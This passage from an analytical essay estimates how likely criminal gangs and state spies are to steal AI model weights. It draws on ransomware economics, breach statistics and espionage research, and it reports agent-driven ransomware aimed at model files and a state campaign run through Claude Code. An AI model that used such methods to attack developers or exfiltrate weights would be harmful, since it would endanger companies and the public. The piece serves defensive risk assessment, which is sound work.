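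Anthropic's own statements make an unqualified SL3 rating hard to defend. Nevo and colleagues designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, but Anthropic doesn't claim to stop insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. The essay also describes Anthropic's recent lapses as signs of "a low baseline security posture", which seems inconsistent with SL3. Having a few SL4 measures doesn't settle the rating either, because a thief will look for whatever the company failed to protect.

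A fair guess would probably put Anthropic between SL2 and SL3, but there is too little public evidence to place Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers with any confidence. The exact level matters more for predicting crime than espionage, because a gang or a disgruntled employee might succeed against SL2 but fail against SL3, while RAND expects neither level to stop a standard operation by a capable state.

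### Models that stay inside the company

Developers also have models for internal use only. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes several types, including models built to help with AI research, test versions without safeguards, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. Others have extra ability in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology, so that the developer can learn how much harm a determined user could do.

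The model most worth stealing is probably a general one that is better than anything on sale. In February Anthropic reported that none of its internal models was more capable than Opus 4.6, which it was already selling. By August it had "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than its top model, Mythos, and it did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In one test, models had to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*. On Anthropic's broader index of ability, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress, so it may be worth much more to a rival AI laboratory than to anyone else.

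Thieves also have fewer alternatives to stealing an internal model. A competitor can distill a released model through its API but can't query one that only employees can use. In the earlier example, the extra gain from theft would rise from $80 million to the full $200 million.

The lack of safeguards adds less to an internal model's value than one might expect, because thieves can also remove safeguards from a released model. Filters that run separately from the model aren't in the stolen file. For example, Anthropic sold Fable 5 widely and kept Mythos 5 for invited users, but the two had identical weights. They differed in the filters that blocked dangerous requests, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have had Mythos 5.

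Internal models are in some ways easier to guard. Because they don't serve customers, the developer needs fewer copies and can keep them out of most commercial clouds. But researchers and AI agents also tend to have the widest access to these models, which may increase another kind of exposure.

Unreleased models receive less outside scrutiny because many checks happen at release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" dangerous capabilities needs adequate safeguards before deployment, but only a "Critical" model needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of building and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

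Anthropic does review models before using them internally, and it first deployed Model 2 in places with better controls. But this early review is much shorter and is mostly discussions among key people at the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that some internal models may get no evaluation at all, particularly altered versions that a small team makes for its own research. The essay proposes that companies list all their internal models, assess what a thief could do with each, and protect the riskiest well enough to stop an OC4 operation.

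## Whom ransomware and extortion groups attack

There is far more data on ransomware gangs than on spies, because the gangs attack thousands of organisations a year and many victims call the police, an insurer or a recovery firm. This makes ransomware a good test of how far value, accessibility and guardianship explain who gets attacked.

### Access first, price later

Several groups usually share the work of a ransomware attack. One writes the software that locks the files and rents it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and hand over part of the ransom. Others, called initial access brokers, break into companies and sell the access. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022), in *Ransomware*, listed the next steps: the attackers move from the first computer to others, sometimes copy data out, encrypt the files and then negotiate. Some gangs leave the price out of the ransom note, so the victim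 has to make contact first and the gang can base its demand on the company's revenue.

Ransomware gangs choose whom to break into and how much to demand at separate stages. *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that access to victims' systems does not limit the business, because so many organisations are poorly defended that the supply of victims is "effectively unlimited". When the Cl0p gang used one flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data from more than a thousand victims, it seems to have had trouble managing them all.

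Access is also cheap. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, reports in its quarterly *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the median ransom payment was $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. A gang therefore recovers what it spends on access if one victim in 340 pays the median ransom. The time its members spend inside each network and in negotiations is probably a bigger expense.

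Ransomware gangs know a good deal about their victims before negotiations begin. NCC Group's *We wait because we know you* analysed more than 700 negotiations from 2019 and 2020 and concluded that the attackers already knew how much victims would pay. According to Trend Micro's *Examining Ransomware Payments From a Data Science Lens*, the victim's revenue is one of their main considerations. Gangs can look up revenue in commercial databases, and they sometimes find the victim's insurance policy on its own network.

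Most gangs choose targets that are easy to break into and base their demands on how valuable the target is. Security Affairs' *Ransomware payments hit record low* reports that in the third quarter of 2025 gangs mostly exploited unpatched systems, exposed remote access and stolen passwords, and showed little preference for particular industries.

Some groups choose victims for their value. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies and costly, targeted intrusions into large ones. In 2026 a group called Silent Ransom targeted prominent law firms, which hold client secrets that are useful for extortion. Its members phoned employees while posing as IT support, and some went to offices in person and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. Groups like this are a greater threat to a leading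 AI laboratory than the high-volume gangs are.

### Size and sector

Organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees made up 75.8 per cent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, and larger ones 19.2 per cent. The median victim had 750 employees. Software services was the most common sector, at 17.2 per cent, ahead of healthcare at 14.1 per cent and professional services at 13.1 per cent. Coveware suggests that attackers favour software companies because these companies hold customers' data and passwords and their outages disrupt other businesses. Most AI developers would share these features.

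Small companies far outnumber large ones, so victim counts alone don't show how often companies of each size are hit. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) compares the number of publicly recorded security incidents in each revenue band with the number of companies in it, so a higher figure means more incidents per company.

| Annual revenue | Relative frequency in 2009 | Relative frequency in 2024 |
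|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 17 | 7.2 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 110 | 32 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 530 | 77 |
| Over $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 |

In 2024 a company earning $1 billion to $10 billion had about 60 times as many recorded incidents as one earning under $10 million, down from about 460 times as many in 2009. Cyentia Institute speculates that the gap narrowed because criminals moved towards high-volume attacks and large companies spent heavily on security.

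Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret, because a large company can pay more but also has more staff to trick, more computers to break into and more legal duties to disclose an attack. The table doesn't separate the effects of value, accessibility and reporting. Coveware also considers the number of employees a weak predictor of extortion risk.

Larger organisations are better guarded. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 46 per cent of victims with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 34 per cent of those with 100 to 250. Sophos surveyed 2,158 organisations in 17 countries, all of which had been attacked, so its figures don't cover the companies that gangs passed over.

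Large companies' cyber insurance claims tend to be much bigger than smaller companies' claims. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, 98 per cent of them from companies with revenue under $2 billion. Of these smaller companies' claims, 0.7 per cent reached $5 million, compared with 24 per cent of the larger companies' claims. The larger companies accounted for 51 per cent of all costs, according to Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs*.

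### Effort, revenue and backups

Dutch police reports show more directly how gangs match their effort to the victim. Meurs, Junger and colleagues gathered 453 reports from January 2019 to July 2022 and analysed 353 of them, leaving out failed attacks and attacks on individuals. At one extreme, the eCh0raix gang locked small storage devices and charged every victim a fixed price. It demanded €750 on average from victims with average revenue of €1.3 million. The Conti gang, which carried out nearly every step on the researchers' list, demanded an average of €6.6 million from victims with median revenue of €31 million.

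Across all the cases, attackers demanded more when they had copied data out or used rented ransomware. They also seemed to demand more from victims with higher revenue, though this link was less clear. These patterns fit the idea that gangs invest more where they expect to earn more, but the files don't show whether a gang chose a rich victim and then worked hard, or learned during the attack that the victim was rich. The opening demand was missing in 55.5 per cent of cases, so the researchers had to estimate it from the rest of the data.

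*Ransomware Economics*, a follow-up by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, added cases from a firm that helps victims recover, for a total of 481 successful attacks. Companies with more revenue were no more likely to pay, but those that did pay paid more. A company with ten times the revenue would pay perhaps only a third to a half more, depending on whether one uses the researchers' stated estimate or the coefficient in their results. Payments were about 4.4 times as large when the gang had copied data and nearly three times as large when the victim had insurance.

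Information and communication technology companies made up 14.7 per cent of the victims but only 5.2 per cent of the Dutch economy on the study's measure of sector size. That measure is rough, because the listed sectors add up to about 120 per cent, but a fair amount of error would still leave a gap. The sector also paid the most in total, about €17 million out of €50 million.

Backups made the biggest difference to whether a victim paid. Only 11 per cent of victims who could fully restore their files paid, compared with 58 per cent of those whose backups were useless. If a gang locks an AI developer's weights, backups remove most of the threat, but they do not help if the gang has copied the weights and threatens to publish them.

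*An empirical study of ransomware attacks on organizations* (Connolly, Wall and colleagues, 2020) examined 55 attacks on 50 organisations in Britain and North America to find out what makes an attack more severe. Weak security made the damage worse, but the organisation's size made no difference. Attackers who chose their victim deliberately did more harm than opportunists. Every organisation in the study had been attacked, so it can't show which organisations are more likely to be attacked. The researchers assumed that small and large ones face about the same chance.

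### What leak sites leave out

Many lists of ransomware victims come from leak sites, web pages where gangs name victims to pressure them. Victims who pay quickly usually stay off these sites. If a gang broke into 100 law firms and 100 builders, and half the law firms but only a tenth of the builders paid quickly, its leak site would name 50 law firms and 90 builders. Anyone counting the names would wrongly conclude that the gang prefers builders.

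Gangs can also exaggerate, and attackers without a leak site don't appear in leak-site data. In Coveware's figures for the second quarter of 2026, "lone wolf" attackers had the largest share of cases, 17 per cent, and many of them probably have no such site.

Massengale and Huff (2025), in *Assessing and Prioritizing Ransomware Risk Based on Historical Victim Data*, tried to predict victims from these lists. They discarded early cases, gangs they had no profile for and companies without a detailed description, which left 409 of more than 10,000 cases. They then made about ten altered copies of each victim and an equal number of invented "safe" companies, giving 8,200 records. Their model used a company's country, sector, revenue and staff numbers, together with a gang's recent activity, to predict whether the company was a likely victim of that gang, and it scored 99 per cent.

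That score is weak evidence that the model can predict real attacks. Massengale and Huff split the records into training and test sets after making the copies, so near-duplicates of the same victim almost certainly ended up in both. The data also included no real companies that gangs had left alone. Massengale and Huff made the safe companies by changing the details of real victims, and usually set the gang's activity to zero. The model could therefore get most answers right by predicting no attack whenever the gang was inactive.

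The model also gave weight to a company being American, which Massengale and Huff traced to their own filtering. They had dropped companies with little public information, and American companies tend to have more of it. For the same reason, counts by country are a poor guide to where gangs prefer to attack.

Police data also has gaps. In the follow-up study, 34 of the 55 Dutch companies that went to the recovery firm also told the police. Among victims known only to the police, 21 per cent paid a ransom, compared with 52 per cent of those known only to the recovery firm.

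### How many victims pay

Estimates of the payment rate vary for similar reasons. Sophos found that 48 per cent of victims with encrypted data paid. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated a rate of 28.8 per cent for 2025, down from 63.8 per cent in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Gangs claimed half again as many attacks in 2025 as in the year before, so inflated claims may explain part of that fall. Veeam, which owns Coveware, reports a drop from 77 to 20 per cent over six years.

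Coveware found that when a gang only stole data, 15 per cent of victims paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. This is the most relevant payment rate for weights, because a gang that had stolen them would be demanding money not to release them.

Victims have good reason to doubt that paying a ransom will keep their data private. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 another gang stole customer records from the software company Klue. Somebody apparently paid a ransom, but a separate criminal group turned out to still have samples of the data.

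In the earlier extortion example, the developer should pay at most $25 million. If 15 per cent of such developers paid that much, a gang that had already copied the weights could expect $3.75 million on average. An operation costing $1 million, RAND's ceiling for OC3, would therefore need at least a 27 per cent chance of getting the weights out to break even. Few gangs could count on that against a well-defended laboratory. But a handful of very large payments, many from the law firms, raised Coveware's average to $1.88 million in the same quarter. A laboratory with an unreleased model might also pay far more than usual.

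### From an incident rate to a weight theft

In 2020 the Cyentia Institute estimated the yearly chance of a data breach at 2 per cent for small and mid-sized companies and about 50 per cent for the 250 highest-revenue American companies (Claims Journal, 2020). By those figures, an AI start-up can expect a breach about once every 50 years, and an AI developer inside a company such as Google or Meta about once every two years.

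The 2025 study suggests a smaller gap, putting the yearly chance of an incident at 9.3 per cent for a typical company and 8.4 per cent for a typical company in the information sector. Since 2008 the chance has more than doubled for smaller companies and fallen for the very largest.

Cyentia Institute's definition of an incident covers much more than theft of weights. It includes anything that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information, including defaced websites, fraud, accidental disclosures and system failures. Many incidents involve no intruder, and an intruder may never reach the weights.

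Suppose one incident in ten at the large developer reaches a system with weights. At the start-up it is one in two, because the start-up keeps everything in a single cloud account. Suppose also that one in ten of those intruders copies the weights. These fractions are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works:

| | Large developer | Start-up, 2020 rate | Start-up, 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
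| Yearly chance of an incident | 50% | 2% | 8.4% |
| Share that reach the weights | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those that copy them | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly chance of losing the weights | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.42% |

With the newer rate, the two developers are about equally likely to lose their weights to this sort of attacker, although the large one has far more incidents. The start-up's weights are probably worth much less to whoever gets them. The calculation also leaves out attackers who target a particular model, because incident rates describe the average company of a given size or sector.

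### Ransomware aimed at model files

In July 2026 criminals began to target model files for ransom. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker that uses an AI agent to carry out its break-ins, and that the security company Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER. It got into a server through a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The US government had listed the flaw as exploited more than a year earlier. The attacker then brought in ransomware that looks for about 180 types of file, including the common formats for model weights and training data.

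This software locks the files but cannot send them anywhere. Clark found no leak site and no sign that the attacker copied data out. The attack stops the victim from using its model without giving anyone else a copy.

Clark puts the cost of rebuilding a typical company's fine-tuned model at $75,000 to $500,000, which is roughly the most that a victim without backups would pay to get it back. That would be a decent ransom for these groups, but it is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Frontier developers also run thousands of copies of their models, so locking one server's files would do them little harm. A small company with one customised model, and its training data on the same machine, would find it much harder to recover.

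The evidence comes from a single server. Sysdig's researchers had planted text there for the agent to read, so the server may have been a decoy rather than part of a working business. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* describes the attacker's earlier campaign as the first that a language model ran from start to finish. RUSI disagrees, pointing out that a person still directed the choice of targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack. RUSI's account suggests that AI has so far made attacks cheaper to run without changing who picks the victims.

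In Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (October 2025), Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expected ransomware to shift from stealing sensitive files towards poisoning companies' internal AI models. He said gangs were slow to change because "there's just so much low-hanging fruit out there."

### What the same skills can earn elsewhere

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account. In June an employee downloaded a tampered tool. In September a software engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist, met the supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code. In October the hackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets.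 The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

These methods would work just as well on engineers at an AI laboratory, so reward probably influenced the hackers' choice of target more than skill did. Stolen cryptocurrency is already money, though laundering it takes work. To profit from stolen weights, the hackers would have to find a buyer, collect a ransom or run the model on a lot of chips. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of Binance in four minutes, whereas a frontier model can take days to copy.

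Of the $6.3 billion stolen in the Binance theft, the company froze about $2.85 billion, which leaves $3.45 billion. Binance stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, according to Greig (2026) in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. One success in 58 attempts would bring in an average of about $59 million per attempt. With the same odds, stealing a model worth $400 million would bring in about $7 million per attempt, and few thieves could turn the model into that much cash.

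The $59 million figure is far above what a crew should normally expect, because the theft was a record and many of the 57 attempts may have been minor. But even if the true figure were a tenth as large, weights would have to compete with banks, exchanges and law firms as targets. The comparison applies only to attackers who want money, since cryptocurrency is no substitute for the weights if a government wants to run the model itself.

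### The AI developers that profit-seekers are likely to hit

The most likely victims are small and mid-sized AI companies with exposed servers, unpatched tools and staff who reuse passwords. Gangs will find them while scanning for any way in, and most won't care that the company works on AI. They would take customer records, passwords and the keys that give access to cloud computing and commercial models, then lock whatever they could. JADEPUFFER searched for such keys in both of its known campaigns.

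Ransomware gangs will steal some weights by accident. RUSI describes gangs that use scripts to copy entire databases and then lack the people or the English to sort through them. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which a gang could copy in about 19 minutes at 100 megabits per second. A gang could steal a small developer's only product without noticing. It would also struggle to sell the model, because buyers can get similar ones for free.

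The leading laboratories are more likely to face the groups that target large, rich companies. These groups would probably steal customer data and internal documents, which are smaller than the weights, easier to reach through an employee's account, and familiar as blackmail material. A gang that came across frontier weights would surely try to sell or ransom them, but planning an operation to steal them looks like a poor use of its time.

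That could change if stolen data became easier to sort and sell. RUSI reports that the group FulcrumSec has used a language model to search stolen files for material to use in negotiations. It also reports that Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for data from ransomware attacks, opened in March 2026. If buyers for models appeared there, a gang that had copied weights by accident would have a reason to look through its files, and other gangs might start to steal weights on purpose.

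## Whom state espionage attacks

In state espionage, the government usually decides what it wants first. Its spy agency then finds out who has it, and hackers or recruiters look for a way in. A ransomware gang usually breaks in wherever it can and then works out what the victim will pay, so strong security may persuade it to try another company. But an agency with orders to get a particular missile design has only a few places to look.

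### Priorities, patience and punishment

State hackers sometimes gain access to networks before they know what to do with it. In April 2025 the software company SAP fixed a flaw in its NetWeaver product, and several suspected Chinese espionage groups then used it against customers who had not installed the fix. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, the intruders it observed only set up ways back in and looked around. An AI developer could therefore have a spy on its network before any official has decided its models are worth stealing.

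A state can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and an agency makes four a year for five years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. This figure overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that the attempts are independent, when defenders learn from the failures they notice and the same barrier may stop all 20.

American University's summary of *Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (2026), by the political scientist William Akoto, explains this persistence by the large fixed costs states must pay to build skills and dedicated hacking units before sustained activity begins. State hackers also stay inside networks longer than criminals do. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 122 days in espionage and nine days in ransomware. At 10 megabits per second, an intruder could send out a 3-terabyte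 model four times in 122 days.

Hackers who work for their own government from inside its borders have little to fear from foreign police, so most of the penalty falls on the government, through sanctions or public accusations. These penalties can have some effect. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support the online theft of intellectual property. *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (Yoo and Lee, 2026) reports that recorded Chinese espionage against the United States fell significantly in 2016, though sceptics think the hackers only changed their methods.

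An employee who steals for a foreign government risks up to 15 years in an American prison and a fine of up to $5 million (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026, *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*).

### Rivals spy on rivals

*Who spies on whom* (Akoto, 2024) compared pairs of countries around the world by the complexity of their products and by how often they hacked each other for economic secrets. The more the two countries' products differed in complexity, the less likely they were to spy on each other. Akoto's explanation is that attackers want information they can use. A country that can't make turbine blades, for example, gains little from the plans for a jet engine.

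In *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage*, Akoto (2025) accepts that countries also steal to reduce their dependence on imports, but considers rivalry between similar industries the stronger predictor of theft. In 2012, for example, hackers stole trade secrets from the American solar panel maker SolarWorld while China was building up its own solar industry. Akoto also warns that cutting off trade may lead to more spying, because a country that can't buy a technology has more reason to steal it.

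Yoo and Lee tested that last idea on more than 700,000 records, each covering one country's behaviour towards another in one year between 2001 and 2020. Countries under export sanctions carried out about two and a half times as many recorded espionage operations against the country that imposed them, though the margin of error is wide, from roughly 1.2 to 5.4 times. Espionage can also provoke sanctions, so Yoo and Lee first predicted which countries would face sanctions and then allowed for the part they couldn't predict. When they repeated the test with EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents that runs to 2024 and includes attackers without state backing, the figure fell to about two times.

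Rivalry had a far larger effect than sanctions. Yoo and Lee's main estimate implies that a country carries out about 140 times as many recorded operations against a strategic rival as against an otherwise similar country. Each additional operation in one year was also associated with about a third more operations the next year, which is consistent with Akoto's account of persistence. The evidence for Akoto's finding about similar economies was weaker. The effect was in the expected direction in every version of the test, but it was statistically significant only with the EuRepoC data.

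China's spying does not fit the statistics neatly. Yoo and Lee's sanctions database lists China as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017, but recorded Chinese espionage against the United States began to rise in 2006. Yoo and Lee point out that the United States had already tightened its export rules in 2007, and that the Chinese group APT41 reportedly stepped up its attacks on American chip companies after new controls on advanced chips in 2022. Sanctions probably did more to change what China's hackers looked for than to start the hacking.

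The United States and China are rivals with similar AI industries, and the United States restricts sales of AI chips to China. Rivalry, similarity and sanctions therefore all predict Chinese espionage against American AI developers. But these studies compare countries, so they don't show which American developers are more likely to be attacked.

### What East Germany gained by spying

Few governments leave enough records to work out whether their industrial espionage was worthwhile. East Germany is an exception because a database kept by its secret police, the Stasi, happened to survive the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of information that informants abroad supplied between 1970 and 1989.

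Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, tested whether East German industries that received more of this information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. They used the Stasi's keywords to match each item to an industry. They then compared productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital), allowing for ordinary research spending and how far behind each industry started. The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, so their 2017 draft repeats the test using only informants who were already active at the start, and again using cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects.

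ITIF (2022), an American think tank, reports a final estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of stolen information narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 7.3 percentage points. For the whole economy, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying.

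The size of the overall gain is uncertain. The 2017 draft put the average productivity gap at 189 per cent and estimated that it would have been 6.3 points larger without espionage. By a rough conversion, that would have lowered East Germany's relative productivity by only about 2 per cent. Both versions found a benefit, and in some industries it was large. The draft estimated that without espionage the gap in electronics would have been 562 per cent instead of 416 per cent.

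ITIF (2020) cites a more striking figure from another early version, in which an €11 million programme brought in €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. The €11 million looks too low for two decades of work by a department that had about 260 full-time staff by 1988, and may cover only one year.

Some historians doubt that the Stasi was good at this. In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin uses the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of its most capable spies, to argue that the agency wasted considerable time and resources. Glitz and Meyersson found that stolen technology tended to displace East Germany's own research. A country that relies on theft may therefore get better products in the short term but have fewer people able to design later ones.

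Most of East Germany's gain from Stasi espionage came from a few high-quality items, and the gain was greatest in industries already close to the West German frontier. Frontier weights are a single item of very high quality, and they would help a country a few months behind in AI much more than one with no laboratories. The Stasi's informants were often mid-ranking engineers, so an AI developer that worries only about its senior researchers may overlook similar recruits.

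East Germany had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo, and its spies mostly couldn't copy files over a network. The Barcelona School of Economics paper *The benefits of industrial espionage* acknowledges these differences but argues that strongly centralised governments such as China's and Russia's may turn stolen knowledge into productivity in much the same way.

### Which companies and sectors spies attack

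Kao and Tadepalli searched court records, government announcements, news and security firms' reports for economic espionage against American companies between 1995 and 2024. They found 164 attempts, 79 per cent of them linked to China. The semiconductor industry was the most frequent target. More than half of the victims they could rank were among the three largest listed companies in a narrowly defined industry. Of the industries that spies targeted, 88 per cent made products with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47 per cent of all industries.

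A leading AI developer fits this profile closely, but the profile is probably a little exaggerated because large companies have more staff to notice a theft and more lawyers to pursue it. Some of the suspects were also working for themselves, hoping to found a start-up with what they took.

The thieves got the information out in 77 per cent of the 164 cases, but this figure can't be used to estimate how often espionage succeeds. The data leave out successful thefts that nobody noticed, as well as many failed attempts that never reached a court or a newspaper.

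Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches of all kinds, mostly by criminals. The last column below gives the approximate number of espionage breaches in each sector, calculated by multiplying the sector's breaches by the share with an espionage motive. The numbers are approximate because investigators don't learn the motive in every case.

| Sector | Breaches | Share with an espionage motive | Implied espionage breaches |
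|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 597 | 71% | 420 |
| Public administration | 2,410 | 33% | 800 |
| Education | 1,252 | 21% | 260 |
| Information | 1,099 | 16% | 180 |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 15% | 410 |
| Professional services | 2,558 | 5% | 130 |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 2% | 30 |

A sector's espionage share can mislead because it also depends on how many criminals attack that sector. Spies seem to have breached about as many manufacturers as utilities, but manufacturers also suffered many ransomware attacks, so espionage is a much smaller share of their breaches. An AI developer might count as an information company or as a professional services firm, and the espionage share is three times as high in one of those sectors as in the other.

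The shares also change a lot from year to year. TechInformed reported from Verizon's previous edition that espionage's share had risen from 3 to 20 per cent in manufacturing and from 5 to 12 per cent in healthcare. A year later, the shares had fallen to 15 and 2 per cent. Foreign governments are unlikely to have lost interest in hospitals that quickly, and a change in which investigators sent Verizon their cases could produce the same pattern.

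High-tech companies made up 17 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, more than any other sector. Espionage groups were 16 per cent of the attackers it came across, up from 8 per cent in 2024. Mandiant couldn't determine the goal of another 37 per cent. If those groups had the same mix of motives as the rest, the espionage share would be about 25 per cent.

State hackers attacked some of these victims only to reach somebody else. In one case Mandiant describes, a Chinese group broke into an online software provider, used that access to reach an American government body, and took files on national security and trade. The group also broke into an American legal organisation. An AI developer with government customers may face the same kind of attack even if nobody wants its weights.

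### What the public record leaves out

Most public knowledge of state hacking comes from companies that sell security. *A tale of two cybers* (2020), by Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, found that these companies prefer to report sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and neglect charities, activists and other civil society groups that can't afford expensive protection. The reports work "as much as advertising as intelligence", and the datasets that academics build from them also underrepresent attacks on civil society.

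Verizon's figures for small and medium-sized businesses may have a similar problem. Verizon recorded money as the motive in 100 per cent of the 7,152 breaches it examined at these companies. Spies may leave small companies alone, but espionage is also harder to notice than ransomware, which comes with a ransom note. A small company may never find out that a careful spy has stolen its files. University AI groups and small start-ups are therefore probably under-represented among known victims.

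The bias can also distort where victims appear to be. Akoto wrote in 2024 that economic espionage appears to involve only a small number of advanced economies. But The Strategist's *Combating the cyber heists that are costing the global economy* compares private-sector victims in 2014 and 2020, using the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of state-sponsored operations, and finds increasing numbers of cases in developing economies. Hackers may have moved into new countries, or security companies may have detected more attacks there because they had gained customers.

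The leading AI laboratories are famous and can pay for good investigators, so the public may hear about a larger share of ordinary attacks on them than on obscure companies. But they also have strong reasons to keep a serious theft quiet, including their investors and government contracts. The experts RAND interviewed thought that most top-level operations never become public.

Suppose there are five leading laboratories, and each has a 20 per cent chance per year of losing its weights to a state. If every theft came to light, the chance of three years passing without a public case would be only 3.5 per cent, so three such years would be good evidence that the risk is lower. But if only one theft in ten came to light, the chance would be 74 per cent. Estimating the risk of state theft from public cases therefore requires knowing how often such thefts come to light, and nobody outside the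 intelligence agencies has a good figure.

### A list of about thirty targets

TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) mentions the first documented case of an AI carrying out a state-sponsored attack. The best-known case of this kind is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organisations around the world and had got into a few of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

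The list looks like the work of an intelligence agency that serves several customers. Criminals seeking money would be unlikely to target a government office, and a service interested only in AI would have no reason to target a chemical company. Anthropic did not name the targets, so it isn't clear whether any of the technology companies develops AI models. Even if several do, the group was also interested in at least three other subjects.

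Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many organisations. The additional targets would be organisations that were previously not worth the effort, which might include second-rank AI developers.

The group behind the campaign got what it wanted from Claude without stealing the weights. It opened accounts and disguised its purpose, which is far easier. But Anthropic could see the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. A group that loses its best tool mid-operation has good reason to want a copy that nobody can switch off, though an open-weight model might do instead.

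### How the states differ

All of these states could probably find the few dozen chips needed to run one copy of a frontier model. They differ more in what they would use the model for and what else they could get instead. The entries on ability and alternatives are judgements, since no government publishes this information.

| Attacker | Main motive | Ability to use stolen weights | Alternatives |
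|---|---|---|---|
| China | Industrial know-how, military strength, catching up in AI | Very high, with a shortage of chips for large-scale use | Its own models, distillation, hiring researchers |
| Russia | Military and political intelligence, getting round sanctions | Enough for its agencies, little for a large public service | Chinese open-weight models, misuse of commercial ones |
| North Korea | Money and weapons technology | Probably a few copies on rented or smuggled chips | Stealing cryptocurrency, open-weight models |
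| Iran | Probably military and regional intelligence | Probably a few copies | Open-weight models, misuse of commercial ones |
| Allied services | Helping their own industries, depending less on America | High in several countries | Buying access, cooperation between governments, their own developers |

China has the strongest reason to steal model weights, even though it also has the best alternatives to theft. Its laboratories could study a stolen model, use it in their research and train their next model with its help. This fits Akoto's argument that secrets are worth most to a similar economy. Centrum Balticum (2026), a Finnish research centre on the Baltic region, describes widespread Chinese efforts in Europe to acquire advanced know-how by legal and covert means. If China only wants to keep up commercially, it may not need to steal, because Chinese companies already gain a lot from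 distillation.

Centrum Balticum lists Russia's priorities in Europe as getting round sanctions, gathering military and political intelligence, and destabilising societies. A stolen model could help with all of these, but a free Chinese one would probably be good enough for most of this work. Russia's main reason to steal frontier weights would be to get the newest hacking ability before others can defend against it. Its intelligence services are capable enough that a developer shouldn't rule them out just because Russia's AI industry is weak.

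North Korea has stolen technology as well as money. Yoo and Lee describe the theft of F-15 fighter blueprints between 2013 and 2016 and a break-in at the shipbuilder Daewoo in 2016. But six of the North Korean groups Mandiant found in 2025 were after money, and the $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, was worth far more than a model the regime could barely use. A North Korean employee inside the company is the more likely danger. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities, and the median one lasted 122 days. A worker who took the job for the salary could get access to weights by accident, and the regime might then sell or use them.

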